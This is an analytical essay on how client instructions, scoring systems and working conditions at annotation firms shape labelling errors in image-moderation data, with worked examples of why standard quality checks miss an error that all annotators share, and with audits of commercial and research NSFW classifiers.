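Researchers who have spent time inside annotation firms tend to blame bad labels on the client, whereas most of the suspected causes so far have been traits of the annotators, such as their norms, their politics or the slang they don't know. These researchers argue that annotators don't set the categories or the pace, and that much of what people call annotator bias comes from the instructions and the terms of work.

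### Two firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is the best-known version of this argument. In June and July 2019, the researchers spent several weeks at two annotation firms and held 24 interviews. The firm in Buenos Aires had about 200 annotators, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The firm in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers by the picture. The researchers also interviewed managers at larger firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that buys labels.

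An annotation firm in Sofia labelled faces using categories set by its client, a company developing facial recognition for mobile phones. The client sent pictures of the kind people keep on their phones, with a short set of instructions by email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The seven ethnicities to choose from were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. None clearly fitted someone from the Middle East, where about 98% of the firm's workers came from. The age groups overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be a "boy" or a "man".

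The researchers kept asking how anyone could tell these things from a photograph. The question surprised Ali, the annotator who managed the project (all names are code names). He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" Nobody on the team had asked him any questions about the project. Eva, the firm's founder, said they would have asked the client if they had been unsure, because "we usually obey everything that they say".

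The Buenos Aires firm had a longer chain of command. An annotator's question went to a reviewer, then to the team leader, then to the quality analysts, and finally to the client. Miceli and colleagues found that people at both firms were more likely to send a question upwards than to settle it among themselves.

A team in Buenos Aires once worked without this guidance. A potential client sent footage of a petrol station and let the team invent its own categories for the vehicles. The annotators wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate category, and several worried that they didn't know what the client expected. The quality analyst explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

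Miceli and colleagues give two main reasons why workers so rarely objected. The categories seemed self-evident to most annotators, and they assumed that whoever was paying knew best. There were also practical reasons. Many annotators in Sofia did not know what their labels were for, so they could not judge whether a category suited the purpose. Deadlines were short, and clear orders made the work faster. An intern at the firm thought that clients preferred a contractor "that doesn't ask too many questions". She also said that some staff lacked the vocabulary to explain categories like race and gender to people with a different first language.

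This is good evidence about who chooses the categories, but weaker evidence that annotators' own views don't matter, because the researchers did not compare anyone's labels. Interviewees in Sofia may also have found it hard to criticise a client, because the founder had proposed them for interview, most spoke low to intermediate English, and a colleague interpreted for at least one.

The face project also partly supports the opposite view. The client chose seven ethnicities but did not describe any of them, so annotators assigned the label "Latino" based on their own idea of what a Latino looks like. Ali's confidence about wrinkles also came from him rather than from the client.

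In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction texts for data workers in Latin America and concluded that such documents reproduce the client's view of the world. Since Miceli worked on both studies, the second is not fully independent support for the first.

### What an accuracy score measures

Annotation firms advertise high accuracy. At the Indian firms that Wang and colleagues studied, each reviewer checked every label from four or five annotators, a senior reviewer checked a sample, and a project manager did the final check. Accuracy was usually around 98% when the data left the firm. But this figure measures agreement with the firm's own reviewers, so a correct label counts as a mistake if the reviewer has misread the guidelines.

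Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing two annotation centres in smaller Indian towns and cities. Whenever a reviewer changed a label, the centre recorded the original as the annotator's error. Errors lowered the annotator's accuracy rate, which counted towards a performance score from 1 to 4. The score also covered speed and "goodwill", a number based partly on how compliant the annotator was and how often they took unplanned leave.

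Such a system could reward the wrong label. Suppose an annotator has read the guidelines correctly and knows that a kiss on a beach is acceptable, but expects the reviewer to call 70% of such pictures indecent. Labelling 100 of them "acceptable" would lead to 70 recorded errors, while labelling them all "indecent" would lead to only 30. An annotator who cares about their score will choose "indecent". If the other annotators under that reviewer do the same, they will all repeat the reviewer's misreading.

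Meetings can have the same effect. When the labels of annotators in Sofia visibly differed, Ali called the annotators into the office to agree on one approach. Eva valued these "alignment meetings" because, in her experience, most problems came from differing interpretations rather than laziness. But a meeting makes labels uniform even if the manager's interpretation is wrong.

The distortion in the beach example is an inference from the scoring rules, since neither Indian study compared labels with the client's guidelines. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did observe annotators skipping items. In a project that matched products from online shops, an annotator and her colleagues could not tell whether an item was a film or a video game. One colleague told her to skip it, saying, "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!"

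Skipping can bias a dataset even if nobody guesses. Suppose ten annotators see a photo of two men kissing. Four are sure it is indecent, two are sure it is acceptable, and four are unsure and skip it. Two-thirds of the recorded labels are "indecent", although only four of the ten annotators thought so. Unless somebody counts the skips, the client also loses the best evidence that the guidelines are unclear.

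The annotators at these centres also helped one another, tilting their screens towards a neighbour to ask whether a shopper in a blurry video was picking up an apple or putting it back. This probably improved many labels, but when three annotators have just talked, their matching labels may reflect one opinion rather than three independent ones.

Annotators sometimes lost marks for breaking rules that did not exist. One annotator interviewed by Wang and colleagues had labelled grass along roads for a client, which rejected the work because dry grass had not been separated from gravel, although the guidelines did not mention this. The annotator replied that the difference was hard to see in some pictures, and that it did not matter behind a fence, where a self-driving car would never go. This objection was dismissed as laziness.

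The client probably never learned why the annotators had worked that way. The engineers who order labels told Wang and colleagues that they knew little or nothing about who the annotators were or how they had been trained, and the two groups had no direct way to communicate.

Both Indian studies have a Google researcher, Ding Wang, as an author. Neither focuses on moderation, which matters because a moderation annotator who is unsure how to label a kiss may already have an opinion about it. Few people have strong feelings about gravel, so an annotator who is unsure how to label it has little to go on except the client's wishes.

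### Where the instructions are silent

*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) gives the best evidence that such opinions get into the data. Its researchers interviewed and observed freelancers and outsourcing-firm employees who collect and label pictures by identity concepts, such as demographic categories or items of clothing. They found that workers' own views on identity influenced their decisions, and that social biases could result when the client's instructions did not address those views.

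The moderator who told Ahmad that her video platform had removed its India team made a similar point about sexual content. Ahmad blames unclear policies, but her interviewees had plenty of instructions. A manager at an Indian firm described three weeks of training before any live project, including lessons on the client's country, and a moderator mentioned 80 to 90 pages of guidelines. Guidelines that long can still fail to cover a particular picture, and the more pages there are, the harder it is to find the right one in a hurry.

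Some mistakes would happen even with perfect guidelines. According to Ahmad, a former YouTube moderator complained in 2016 that the company's Indian team had left up a video of schoolboys fighting. YouTube prohibited footage of minors fighting, but the team had taken the boys for adults. The rule was clear, and the mistake didn't involve moral views. Ali's annotators may also have misjudged age when they zoomed in on wrinkles.

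Complaints about Indian moderators may also have a commercial motive. American moderation companies were losing work to contractors abroad, and Ahmad cites one of their slogans, "Outsource to Iowa. Not India." A company that sells cultural familiarity benefits if clients believe foreign moderators lack it.

The two views are compatible, because instructions and norms affect different items. Suppose the guidelines say only "no sexual content". Annotators in Delhi and Denver will both reject pornography and accept a picture of a mountain. But the guidelines don't settle whether a clothed kiss between two women is allowed, so each annotator has to use another standard, which may be their own, their team lead's or what they imagine the client would want. Annotators who disapprove of same-sex couples are then more likely to choose "indecent". The wrong label requires both the gap in the guidelines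 and the disapproval, so neither is the sole cause.

A client can add a line about kissing to its guidelines in an afternoon, but it can't change what a few hundred annotators think of homosexuality, so it matters a great deal whether Clarifai's guidelines mentioned couples.

It is less certain how much an extra line would help. In the 21-country experiment, a definition of extremely offensive language only slightly reduced the differences between regions, though that definition was much vaguer than a rule about kissing. The moderators in Roberts's research reportedly kept removing bikini pictures that the guidelines allowed. Either they didn't know the rule or they ignored it in favour of their own norms. If they ignored it, better wording would have achieved little, and the client would have needed to enforce the rule.

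### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Many gaps arise because clients haven't decided what they are asking for. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways to set up a labelling task. In prescriptive annotation, the client wants every annotator to apply one standard. In descriptive annotation, the client wants to know what the annotators themselves think, including where they differ. Both are legitimate, but Röttger and colleagues argue that clients should deliberately choose one, because mixing rules and opinions serves neither purpose.

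The instruction "Mark all indecent pictures" is one such mixture. It is worded as a rule but doesn't define "indecent", so annotators have to rely on their own opinions. The table shows the instruction rewritten as a rule and as a request for opinions, and applies each version to a photograph of two clothed men kissing.

| Instruction | Label for the kiss | Meaning of an "indecent" label |
|---|---|---|
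| Vague: "Mark all indecent pictures." | Varies by annotator | Unclear: it could be an opinion or a guess at the client's rule |
| Rule: "Mark a picture as indecent only if it shows genitals or a sexual act. Kissing between clothed people is acceptable, whatever their sex. Ignore your own opinion." | Acceptable | An error |
| Opinion: "Do you personally find this picture indecent? There are no wrong answers." | Varies by annotator | This person finds the picture indecent |

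Disagreement has a different meaning in each version. If annotators are told to apply the rule and eight out of ten choose "indecent" against it, the client should find out why, correct the labels and retrain the team. If they are asked for their opinion instead, the same result contains no mistakes. It means that 80% of this pool object to the picture, and the client should keep that share rather than replace it with the majority's answer.

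The client makes the mistake later, if it trains a filter on these opinions and uses the filter to enforce the rule. Clients who receive labels produced under the vague instruction can't tell which of these situations they are in.

Opinions are useful for other purposes. For example, a platform that lets users choose how much indecent content they see might want to know what people in different countries find indecent. But it would need to ask people who resemble those users, and a contractor's staff in one city are a poor sample.

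Annotators will apply a clear rule faithfully even when it is a bad one. If the guidelines had listed same-sex kisses as indecent, a careful team would have labelled every one indecent, and a check against the guidelines would have found no errors. The seven ethnicities in Sofia are a milder case, since better annotators would not have added the missing ones. The criticism of clients is strongest in such cases, because the annotators' own norms don't affect the outcome.

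### What annotators add to the instructions

Even when a client names specific categories, people consider things the instructions don't mention. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. Each person saw about 50 images and said how harmful each one was and whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent.

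One image was generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man. Annotators labelled it "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" four times, and some remarked that the red was supposed to be paint. They had been instructed to give the image priority over the prompt, so "violent" was a reasonable answer. But the image would break a rule against pictures that appear to show blood and not a rule against pictures that do show blood. The client has to decide which rule it wants before it can call any of those labels wrong.

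The instructions did not mention image quality, yet some annotators treated a badly drawn face as a sign of harm. One thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain". A classifier trained on such labels could learn to associate technical flaws with violence.

Annotators in the study also rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Women's average rose from 0.98 for themselves to 1.21 for others, and men's from 0.77 to 1.13. The gap was 0.39 for Latinx annotators and 0.14 for Black annotators. A client who asks whether a picture "might offend people" will therefore probably get stricter labels than one who asks whether it offends the annotator, and the size of the difference will depend on who the annotators are. However, the same people answered both questions and may have assumed their answers should differ.

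Annotators could also leave comments. The researchers had a language model look for moral language and found it in 24.4% of the 5,372 comments but nowhere in the instructions. This suggests that annotators bring their own moral views to a task even when the client asks for neutral judgements, though the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The model counted concern about harming others as moral language, and people can hardly avoid expressing that concern when they explain why an image is harmful. Comments were also optional, and a third of the annotators wrote none.

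*Just a strange pic* states that guidelines influence which images people flag. That is very likely true, but the study describes only one set of instructions, so it can't show how many labels a different set would have changed. Balagopalan and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared different instructions in an experiment with made-up dress codes and meal policies.

### Speed, pay and distress

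Working conditions can spoil labels even when the guidelines are clear. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that her daily target had risen in steps from 30 images to 65. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per image from 16 minutes to just over seven. Rejected work did not count towards the target, so annotators had to correct it on top of the day's quota. Many worked unpaid overtime to keep up.

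Clients often push for these targets. At one of the centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited, a team timed itself on a new mapping project and arrived at 50 tasks an hour. The client expected 60 to 70, which would leave 51 to 60 seconds for a task that took the team 72. A senior manager pointed out that a trial of an hour or so can't show how people perform after weeks of the same work.

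A team lead at the same centre had noticed that annotators who fell behind in the morning made more mistakes in the afternoon. If someone had matched only 30 or 40 products by midday and the target was 250, he expected errors. Neither Indian study reports error rates at different speeds, so this one supervisor's impression is the closest either comes to measuring how speed affects accuracy.

Moderators can have far less time per item. News reports in 2026 described women in India who view up to 800 items a day, which leaves 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. That may be enough for a photograph but too little for a video. Much of the material is also distressing. A moderator who has seen hundreds of violent or sexual images may become numb to them, or may look away before noticing the detail that decides the label. Either could lead to wrong labels, but the number of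 items viewed a day isn't enough to work out how many were mislabelled.

Tiredness mostly causes random errors, but rushing could also cause the same errors across annotators. Given a picture of two men in bed, an annotator with time might check whether they are clothed, while one who is behind schedule may label it "indecent" at a glance. If a whole team takes this shortcut, its labels look just like the result of prejudice, even if some members have nothing against gay couples.

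Pay affects labels mainly through the behaviour it rewards. The freelancers in Sofia were paid per picture, so they lost income when they spent longer on a difficult one. The Indian firms paid salaries, but annotators typically stayed only 12 to 18 months, and some had no annual pay rise. When annotators leave, the firm loses what they learned about a project, including unwritten rulings. None of these studies tested whether higher pay would produce more accurate labels.

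Some annotators submit spam, meaning answers given to get paid without doing the work. Inc. reported in 2025 that spam had been a problem in the work that Scale AI, a large American supplier of labels and other training data, did for Google. How much spam harms a moderation dataset depends on its pattern. Suppose honest annotators err on 5% of pictures, and a fifth of all labels come from spammers who choose at random between "indecent" and "acceptable". The overall error rate is then 14% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%), and a majority vote of three reduces it to about 5%. If the spammers instead always press "indecent" because it is the first button on the screen, their errors all fall on acceptable pictures. The error rate on those pictures is 24%, and about 15% of them are still mislabelled after the vote.

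## Which checks reveal an error that annotators share

Clients' standard checks for spammers and careless annotators work well on random errors but can miss a shared error completely. In an invented dataset of 10,000 images, the same three annotators labelled every image. The guidelines allow pictures of clothed couples, whatever their sex, but all three annotators labelled all 200 harmless pictures of same-sex couples "indecent". They made no other mistakes.

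| Images | Number | Correct label | Label from all three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 3,000 | Indecent | Indecent |
| Harmless, same-sex couple | 200 | Acceptable | Indecent |
| Harmless, man and woman as a couple | 800 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Harmless, anything else | 6,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

### Accuracy and random audits

The labels are 98% accurate, the same figure that the Indian firms in Wang and colleagues' study usually reached. A client would probably accept them, even though they are wrong for every harmless picture of a same-sex couple.

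With a real dataset, the client doesn't know the accuracy and has to estimate it by auditing a sample. If an auditor draws 100 of the 10,000 images at random, about two should show harmless same-sex couples. But there is about a 13% chance that the sample contains none (roughly 0.98 to the power of 100) and a 27% chance that it contains exactly one. An auditor who finds a single wrong label may take it for a misclick and report 99% accuracy. An auditor who shares the annotators' view of same-sex couples will find no mistakes, however large the sample is.

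Testing the trained classifier won't reveal the problem either if the same annotators labelled the test images. A classifier that blocked every image of a same-sex couple and was otherwise right would score 100%, while one that followed the guidelines perfectly would score about 98%.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

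kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In the invented dataset, each annotator labels 32% of the images "indecent" and 68% "acceptable", so chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68², or about 0.565. The annotators agree on every image, so observed agreement is 1. Kappa is therefore (1 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), which is 1, the highest possible value.

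A team with random errors would get a lower score. Suppose two annotators have no prejudice, but each mislabels a random 2% of the images. They are also 98% accurate, but they rarely mislabel the same image, so they agree on 96.1% of the images and their kappa is 0.91. A client who hired the team with the higher kappa would get the shared error, which no majority vote can remove, instead of random errors, which a vote would mostly correct.

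### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose label the client has fixed in advance. The client mixes these items into the ordinary work and retrains or removes annotators who miss too many. This is a good way to catch spammers, since someone who chooses at random between two labels will get about half of them wrong.

Suppose the client picks 50 of the 10,000 images at random and writes the correct label for each. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 shows a harmless same-sex couple, in which case all three annotators get a perfect score. If one image does, the annotators score 98% and still pass. The client could find the problem by checking the results for each question, because all three would have failed the same one. But when all the annotators disagree with the answer key, the client may decide that the key is wrong and delete the question.

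The answer key to the gold questions is sometimes wrong. If the person who wrote it also considers same-sex couples indecent, the questions penalise annotators who follow the guidelines, as a mistaken reviewer would. The same can happen if the client saves effort by turning images with unanimous labels into gold questions, since all 200 images of couples would qualify.

Gold questions reveal a shared error if the client deliberately includes pictures that trigger it. If five questions showed clothed same-sex couples, all three annotators would fail all five.

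### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often each annotator is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. They were working on medical records, where a patient's true answer to a question may be unavailable. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) credits them with the first model of annotators' ability, and labelling tools still use it. Applied to images, it works like this:

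1. Estimate the true labels from the votes. If two of three annotators chose "indecent", the image starts with a 67% probability of being indecent.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these estimates to work out that person's error rates. Each annotator gets one rate for indecent images and another for acceptable ones, because someone may miss a lot of explicit pictures but rarely flag a harmless one. This step also estimates how common each label is overall.
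3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The labelling company Toloka offers a version that alternates between the same two calculations. Dawid and Skene themselves called the procedure "slow but sure".

Weighting annotators by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, and half of all images are indecent. Ana labels a picture "acceptable", while Ben and Carl label it "indecent". If the picture is indecent, the probability of these three labels is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. If it is acceptable, the probability is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. The picture therefore has only about an 11% chance of being indecent (0.018 divided by 0.170), although a majority vote would label it indecent.

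On the invented dataset, the procedure leaves every label unchanged. Every vote is unanimous, so step 1 gives each image's existing label a probability of 100%. In step 2, all three annotators match these estimates on all 10,000 images, so their estimated error rates are zero. Step 3 changes nothing, and the procedure stops.

The procedure would make a lone dissenter look unreliable, even a correct one. If only one of five annotators followed the guidelines on images of couples kissing on the beach, the procedure would estimate that this person misses 6.25% of indecent images (200 of 3,200) and that the other four never make a mistake.

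Estimating the correct label from several annotators' labels fails when the annotators share an error, because the method assumes that they make mistakes independently. If they did, three matching labels would be strong evidence that the label was correct. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved that the error rate of one version of the method is exponentially small, but the proof relies on the same assumption and does not cover errors that come from a norm all the annotators share.

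### Letting a model look for wrong labels

Confident learning needs only one label per image, because it compares the labels with a model's predictions instead of with other annotators' answers. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure, which they also released as free software:

1. Split the images into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three parts and have it predict labels for the fourth. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
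2. Set a threshold for each label. For "acceptable", this is the average probability of "acceptable" that the classifier gives to images with that label.
3. Flag an image if its probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.
4. Remove the flagged images and train the final classifier on the rest.

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0.95, and an annotator has labelled a picture of a mountain "indecent" by mistake. The classifier was trained on many pictures of mountains labelled "acceptable", so it gives this one a 0.99 probability of being acceptable, and the procedure flags the wrong label. But when the classifier predicts a label for a picture of a same-sex couple, it has trained on about 150 others, all labelled "indecent". If it has learned the pattern, it might give the picture a 0.10 probability of being acceptable, and the wrong label stays in the dataset.

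Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. They consider this reasonable for many datasets, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. In the invented dataset, the error rate for acceptable images is 2.9% overall (200 of 7,000), but 100% for images of same-sex couples and zero for the rest. The researchers' main accuracy tests can't show how the method handles such a pattern, because they created the errors by randomly switching labels between classes.

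Confident learning could still catch the mistake if the classifier failed to learn it. A weak classifier might not distinguish the 150 same-sex couples from the 600 or so harmless couples of a man and a woman in its training data, so it might predict "acceptable" for all of them. A more capable classifier is more likely to learn the difference, so a better model can make the check less effective for this kind of error.

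The procedure can even flag the correct labels. Suppose the annotators had labelled 190 of the pictures of couples "indecent" and 10 "acceptable". The classifier might give those 10 a 0.95 probability of being indecent. With a threshold of 0.90 for "indecent", the procedure would remove only the 10 correctly labelled pictures.

### Auditing a named subgroup

A subgroup audit checks the labels for one kind of picture. In the invented dataset, an auditor who looked at ten harmless pictures of same-sex couples would find that all ten had the wrong label. Ten pictures of a man and a woman in similar poses would all have the right label, which would rule out a general objection to kissing as the cause of the errors.

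The auditor first has to find harmless pictures of same-sex couples. Only one image in 50 is of this kind, so finding ten by browsing at random would mean looking at about 500. Searching captions would be faster but would miss pictures whose captions don't mention the couple. The table compares several ways of choosing what to audit.

| Sample | Expected number of wrong labels | Chance of finding none |
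|---|---|---|
| 100 images from the whole dataset | 2 | 13% |
| 300 images from the whole dataset | 6 | 0.2% |
| 100 images with the label "indecent" | 6 | 0.1% |
| 10 harmless pictures of same-sex couples | 10 | 0% |

Sampling only from the "indecent" labels is an easy improvement, and it works even if nobody has thought of same-sex couples beforehand. But it can't find violations that annotators missed, and someone has to look at the mistakes rather than just count them. It is also less effective for smaller subgroups. If the dataset had only 20 such couples, a sample of 100 "indecent" images would contain fewer than one on average.

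For rare subgroups, someone has to know what to look for, because software can't simply test every possibility. If a dataset recorded 30 characteristics for each image, it would have 435 pairs to check. At the usual 5% significance level, about 22 of those checks would raise a false alarm even if the labels contained no bias. Most datasets also wouldn't record the sex of each partner.

People whose pictures a filter might wrongly block are more likely to think of the relevant subgroup. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four queer workshop participants considered a scenario in which a model removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They worried that such systems associate queerness with sexual deviancy. An auditor would need to suspect this in order to look up the 200 couples. The participants did not measure a filter's errors, so their concern remains a hypothesis.

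*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a common filter that selects pictures and captions from the web for training AI models. The researchers estimated which groups each item concerned from its picture, text and source website. They found that the filter excluded material related to LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate. Estimating groups this way makes a large audit possible, but any mistakes in the estimates carry over into the result.

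An auditor also needs guidelines that define the correct label. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three image classifiers on artworks and counted all artistic nudity as safe. By that standard, the classifiers wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of a set of censored contemporary art, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of a set from the online collection WikiArt. Under a policy that bans all nudity, many of the same decisions would be correct.

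### Comparing a second annotator pool

A client can also have a second pool of annotators label the same images. Suppose the second pool labels all 10,000 correctly. The two pools agree on 98% of the images, with a kappa of 0.95, so the summary figures again look excellent. The error becomes visible when someone looks at the 200 images on which the pools disagree, because every one shows a same-sex couple. Having the second pool label a random sample of 1,000 images would be enough, since it would produce about 20 such disagreements.

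Comparing a second pool of annotators with the first doesn't require naming the subgroup beforehand, but it does require choosing a pool that doesn't share the first one's norms, which is hard without some idea of which norms might matter. Davani and colleagues compared agreement within and across pools for their eight regions. This comparison can show whether two pools have different standards, but not which pool followed the guidelines.

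Two pools can also share a bias. Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, asked 98 people from seven ethnic groups to estimate the incomes of people in portrait photographs. The estimates depended on the annotator's ethnicity, but more on the ethnicity of the person pictured. There was no significant sign that the effect of the pictured person's ethnicity varied with the annotator's. If these judgements reflected a stereotype, comparing two of the pools would not have revealed it. But there were only eight portraits per ethnic group, so some of the differences may come from the particular people photographed.

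Haliburton and colleagues also cite advice that different people should label the training data and the test data. In the invented example, this would stop a classifier from getting a perfect score by copying its annotators, but the client would still have to check same-sex couples separately to see more than a two-point drop.

### Matched pairs of pictures

A matched-pair test examines the trained classifier instead of the labels. Dixon and colleagues used sentences that differed in one identity word. For same-sex couples, an equivalent pair would be a photograph of two women with their foreheads touching and a photograph of a man and a woman in the same pose.

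A single pair of pictures, one of a same-sex couple and one of an opposite-sex couple, proves little because some other difference between the pictures could explain a gap in their scores. If the partners' sex made no difference, the same-sex couple would score higher in all ten of ten pairs in only one of 1,024 tests. The tester needs access to the classifier and has to think of testing same-sex couples, but doesn't need the training data.

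Good pairs are much harder to make from pictures than from text. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) explains that a perfect pair would require changing features such as a person's beard or hairline while keeping their identity and everything else the same, which is impossible in practice. The researchers instead edited faces with software and had five people check whether each edit had changed the person's apparent sex and nothing else. This produced 1,352 pairs.

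Another option is to generate both pictures. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used AI to generate sets of scenes that were highly similar except for the gender and race of the person shown. They found significant differences in how models answered questions about these images. A similar set showing couples could test a moderation classifier, though generated pictures may not resemble the ones people post.

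### Three advertisements on Facebook

The musicians Sera and Frankie Golding-Young, a married same-sex couple who perform as Unsung Lilly, ran a matched-pair test in 2020. They had tried to advertise a video that included a picture of them with their foreheads touching, and Facebook rejected it as sexually explicit. In an account for the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida, Sera Golding-Young writes that they appealed and resubmitted the video several times but always got the same answer.

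They then replaced only the picture, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Facebook approved a version with an unromantic photograph of the two women and another with a man and a woman in the same romantic pose.

Facebook admitted that the rejection was a mistake but told the couple that the dancing in the video, not the LGBTQ content, had caused it. This explanation is hard to believe, because the approved versions contained the same dancing. Chance is a more plausible alternative, since different reviewers might have seen the different versions, and the repeated rejections could have been copies of one early decision. The photograph of the man and woman also showed different people, so the sex of one partner was not the only thing that had changed.

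The test makes it likely that the picture of the two women triggered the rejection, but one set of advertisements can't show how often Facebook made such mistakes. It also doesn't show whether a person or an algorithm made this one, and Facebook refused to say.

### The Guardian's test of commercial classifiers

The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) is a larger outside audit. Journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to other businesses. The classifiers detect nudity and pornography, and some also score "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is.

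Microsoft's classifier gave a photograph of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96%, compared with 14% for a photograph of two men in underwear. It classified a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, and Google's classifier rated that picture "very likely" to be racy. Microsoft's also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to perform a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence. Amazon's classifier labelled the same picture "explicit nudity", and Google's gave it the highest possible raciness score.

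The pictures of men and women in underwear were different photographs, so they were not a strict matched pair. Mauro produced a closer match by posing for photographs himself. With a bare chest and long trousers, he scored below 22% for raciness. The score was 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when he held one next to him. The bra clearly raised the score, which is strong evidence that the classifier associates women's clothing with raciness, but the test doesn't show how it would score a man and a woman who were dressed alike.

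The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got 8 views and the picture of the men got 655. Mauro had seen something similar in 2021, when a post with a picture of two women in tube tops got 29 views in an hour and the same text with another picture got 849. These comparisons involve very few posts, and views also depend on who is online and what they click. LinkedIn did not confirm that it had limited the posts or that it used the classifier the journalists had tested.

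None of the companies accepted the main criticism:

- Microsoft investigated and said its initial results did not suggest that such mistakes were disproportionately common for women.
- Google said it was still improving its classifiers in a "complex and evolving space".
- Amazon said its product only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not decide whether a picture is appropriate.
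- LinkedIn said it combines automated methods, human reviewers and reports from members, and uses algorithms responsibly.

Microsoft's answer could be true even if every score in the article is accurate. Individual examples show that a classifier makes mistakes, but only error rates for many comparable pictures can show whether it makes more mistakes on pictures of women. The Guardian published no such rates, and its article includes none from Microsoft. Testers had been able to drag a picture into Microsoft's demonstration page, but after Microsoft changed the page they needed an account and some code.

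### Why an outside test can't identify the annotators' part

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the newspaper that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures. The article also suggests that the annotators may have come from a more conservative culture. Both explanations are plausible, but the journalists could not confirm either because they saw only the pictures they submitted and the scores they got back.

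As with Perspective API, the cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the choice of data. Annotators may have labelled women in underwear more harshly than men, the client may have listed bras as a sign of raciness, or most training pictures showing bras may have been correctly labelled pornography. To find out which, an investigator would need the guidelines and a sample of the labelled training pictures, which other annotators would then relabel. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype* (2023) recommends asking companies who did the labelling and whether anyone has audited it.

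### False alarms for women and men

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports the error rates that the newspaper lacked, though for different products. The peer-reviewed study tested three classifiers that researchers use to remove "not safe for work" (NSFW) images from datasets and from the output of image generators. The researchers ran the classifiers on two collections of photographs, GCC and MSCOCO, and treated every picture as harmless, so any flag counted as a false alarm.

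| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The women in the flagged pictures were mostly doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Few pictures of men were flagged, and many of those men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the result and found that all three classifiers tended to focus on women's faces.

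The researchers did not match the pictures for clothing or pose, so these could explain some of the gap. The GCC pictures came from the web, where women may appear in more revealing clothes than men. This could help explain why the gaps are larger in GCC than in MSCOCO, but it would not explain the attention to faces. The researchers also did not measure how much pornography each classifier missed, so a classifier with few false alarms is not necessarily a better filter.

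CLIP-distance helps show whether annotators are to blame when a filter flags women more often than men, because it was not trained on images they had labelled indecent. It compares each image with 17 concepts expressed in words and flags any image close enough to one of them. In one collection it still flagged women more often than men, along with some pictures of sausages and doughnuts. A filter can therefore flag women more often without having learned to do so from annotators' "indecent" labels.

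The direction of a bias is also hard to guess. All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, the opposite of what Raji described at Clarifai. For CLIP-classifier on GCC, the rates were 8.4% for lighter-skinned people and 1.9% for darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues advise caution, since the collection had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people.

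Small details in the pictures can change such results considerably. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) altered features unrelated to gender in four common test sets, including the one that supplied the gender labels for GCC. Hiding 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed measures of gender bias by up to 175% in models that generate text about images. The study did not test NSFW classifiers, but its results are a good reason to prefer closely matched pairs and to repeat a test with different pictures.

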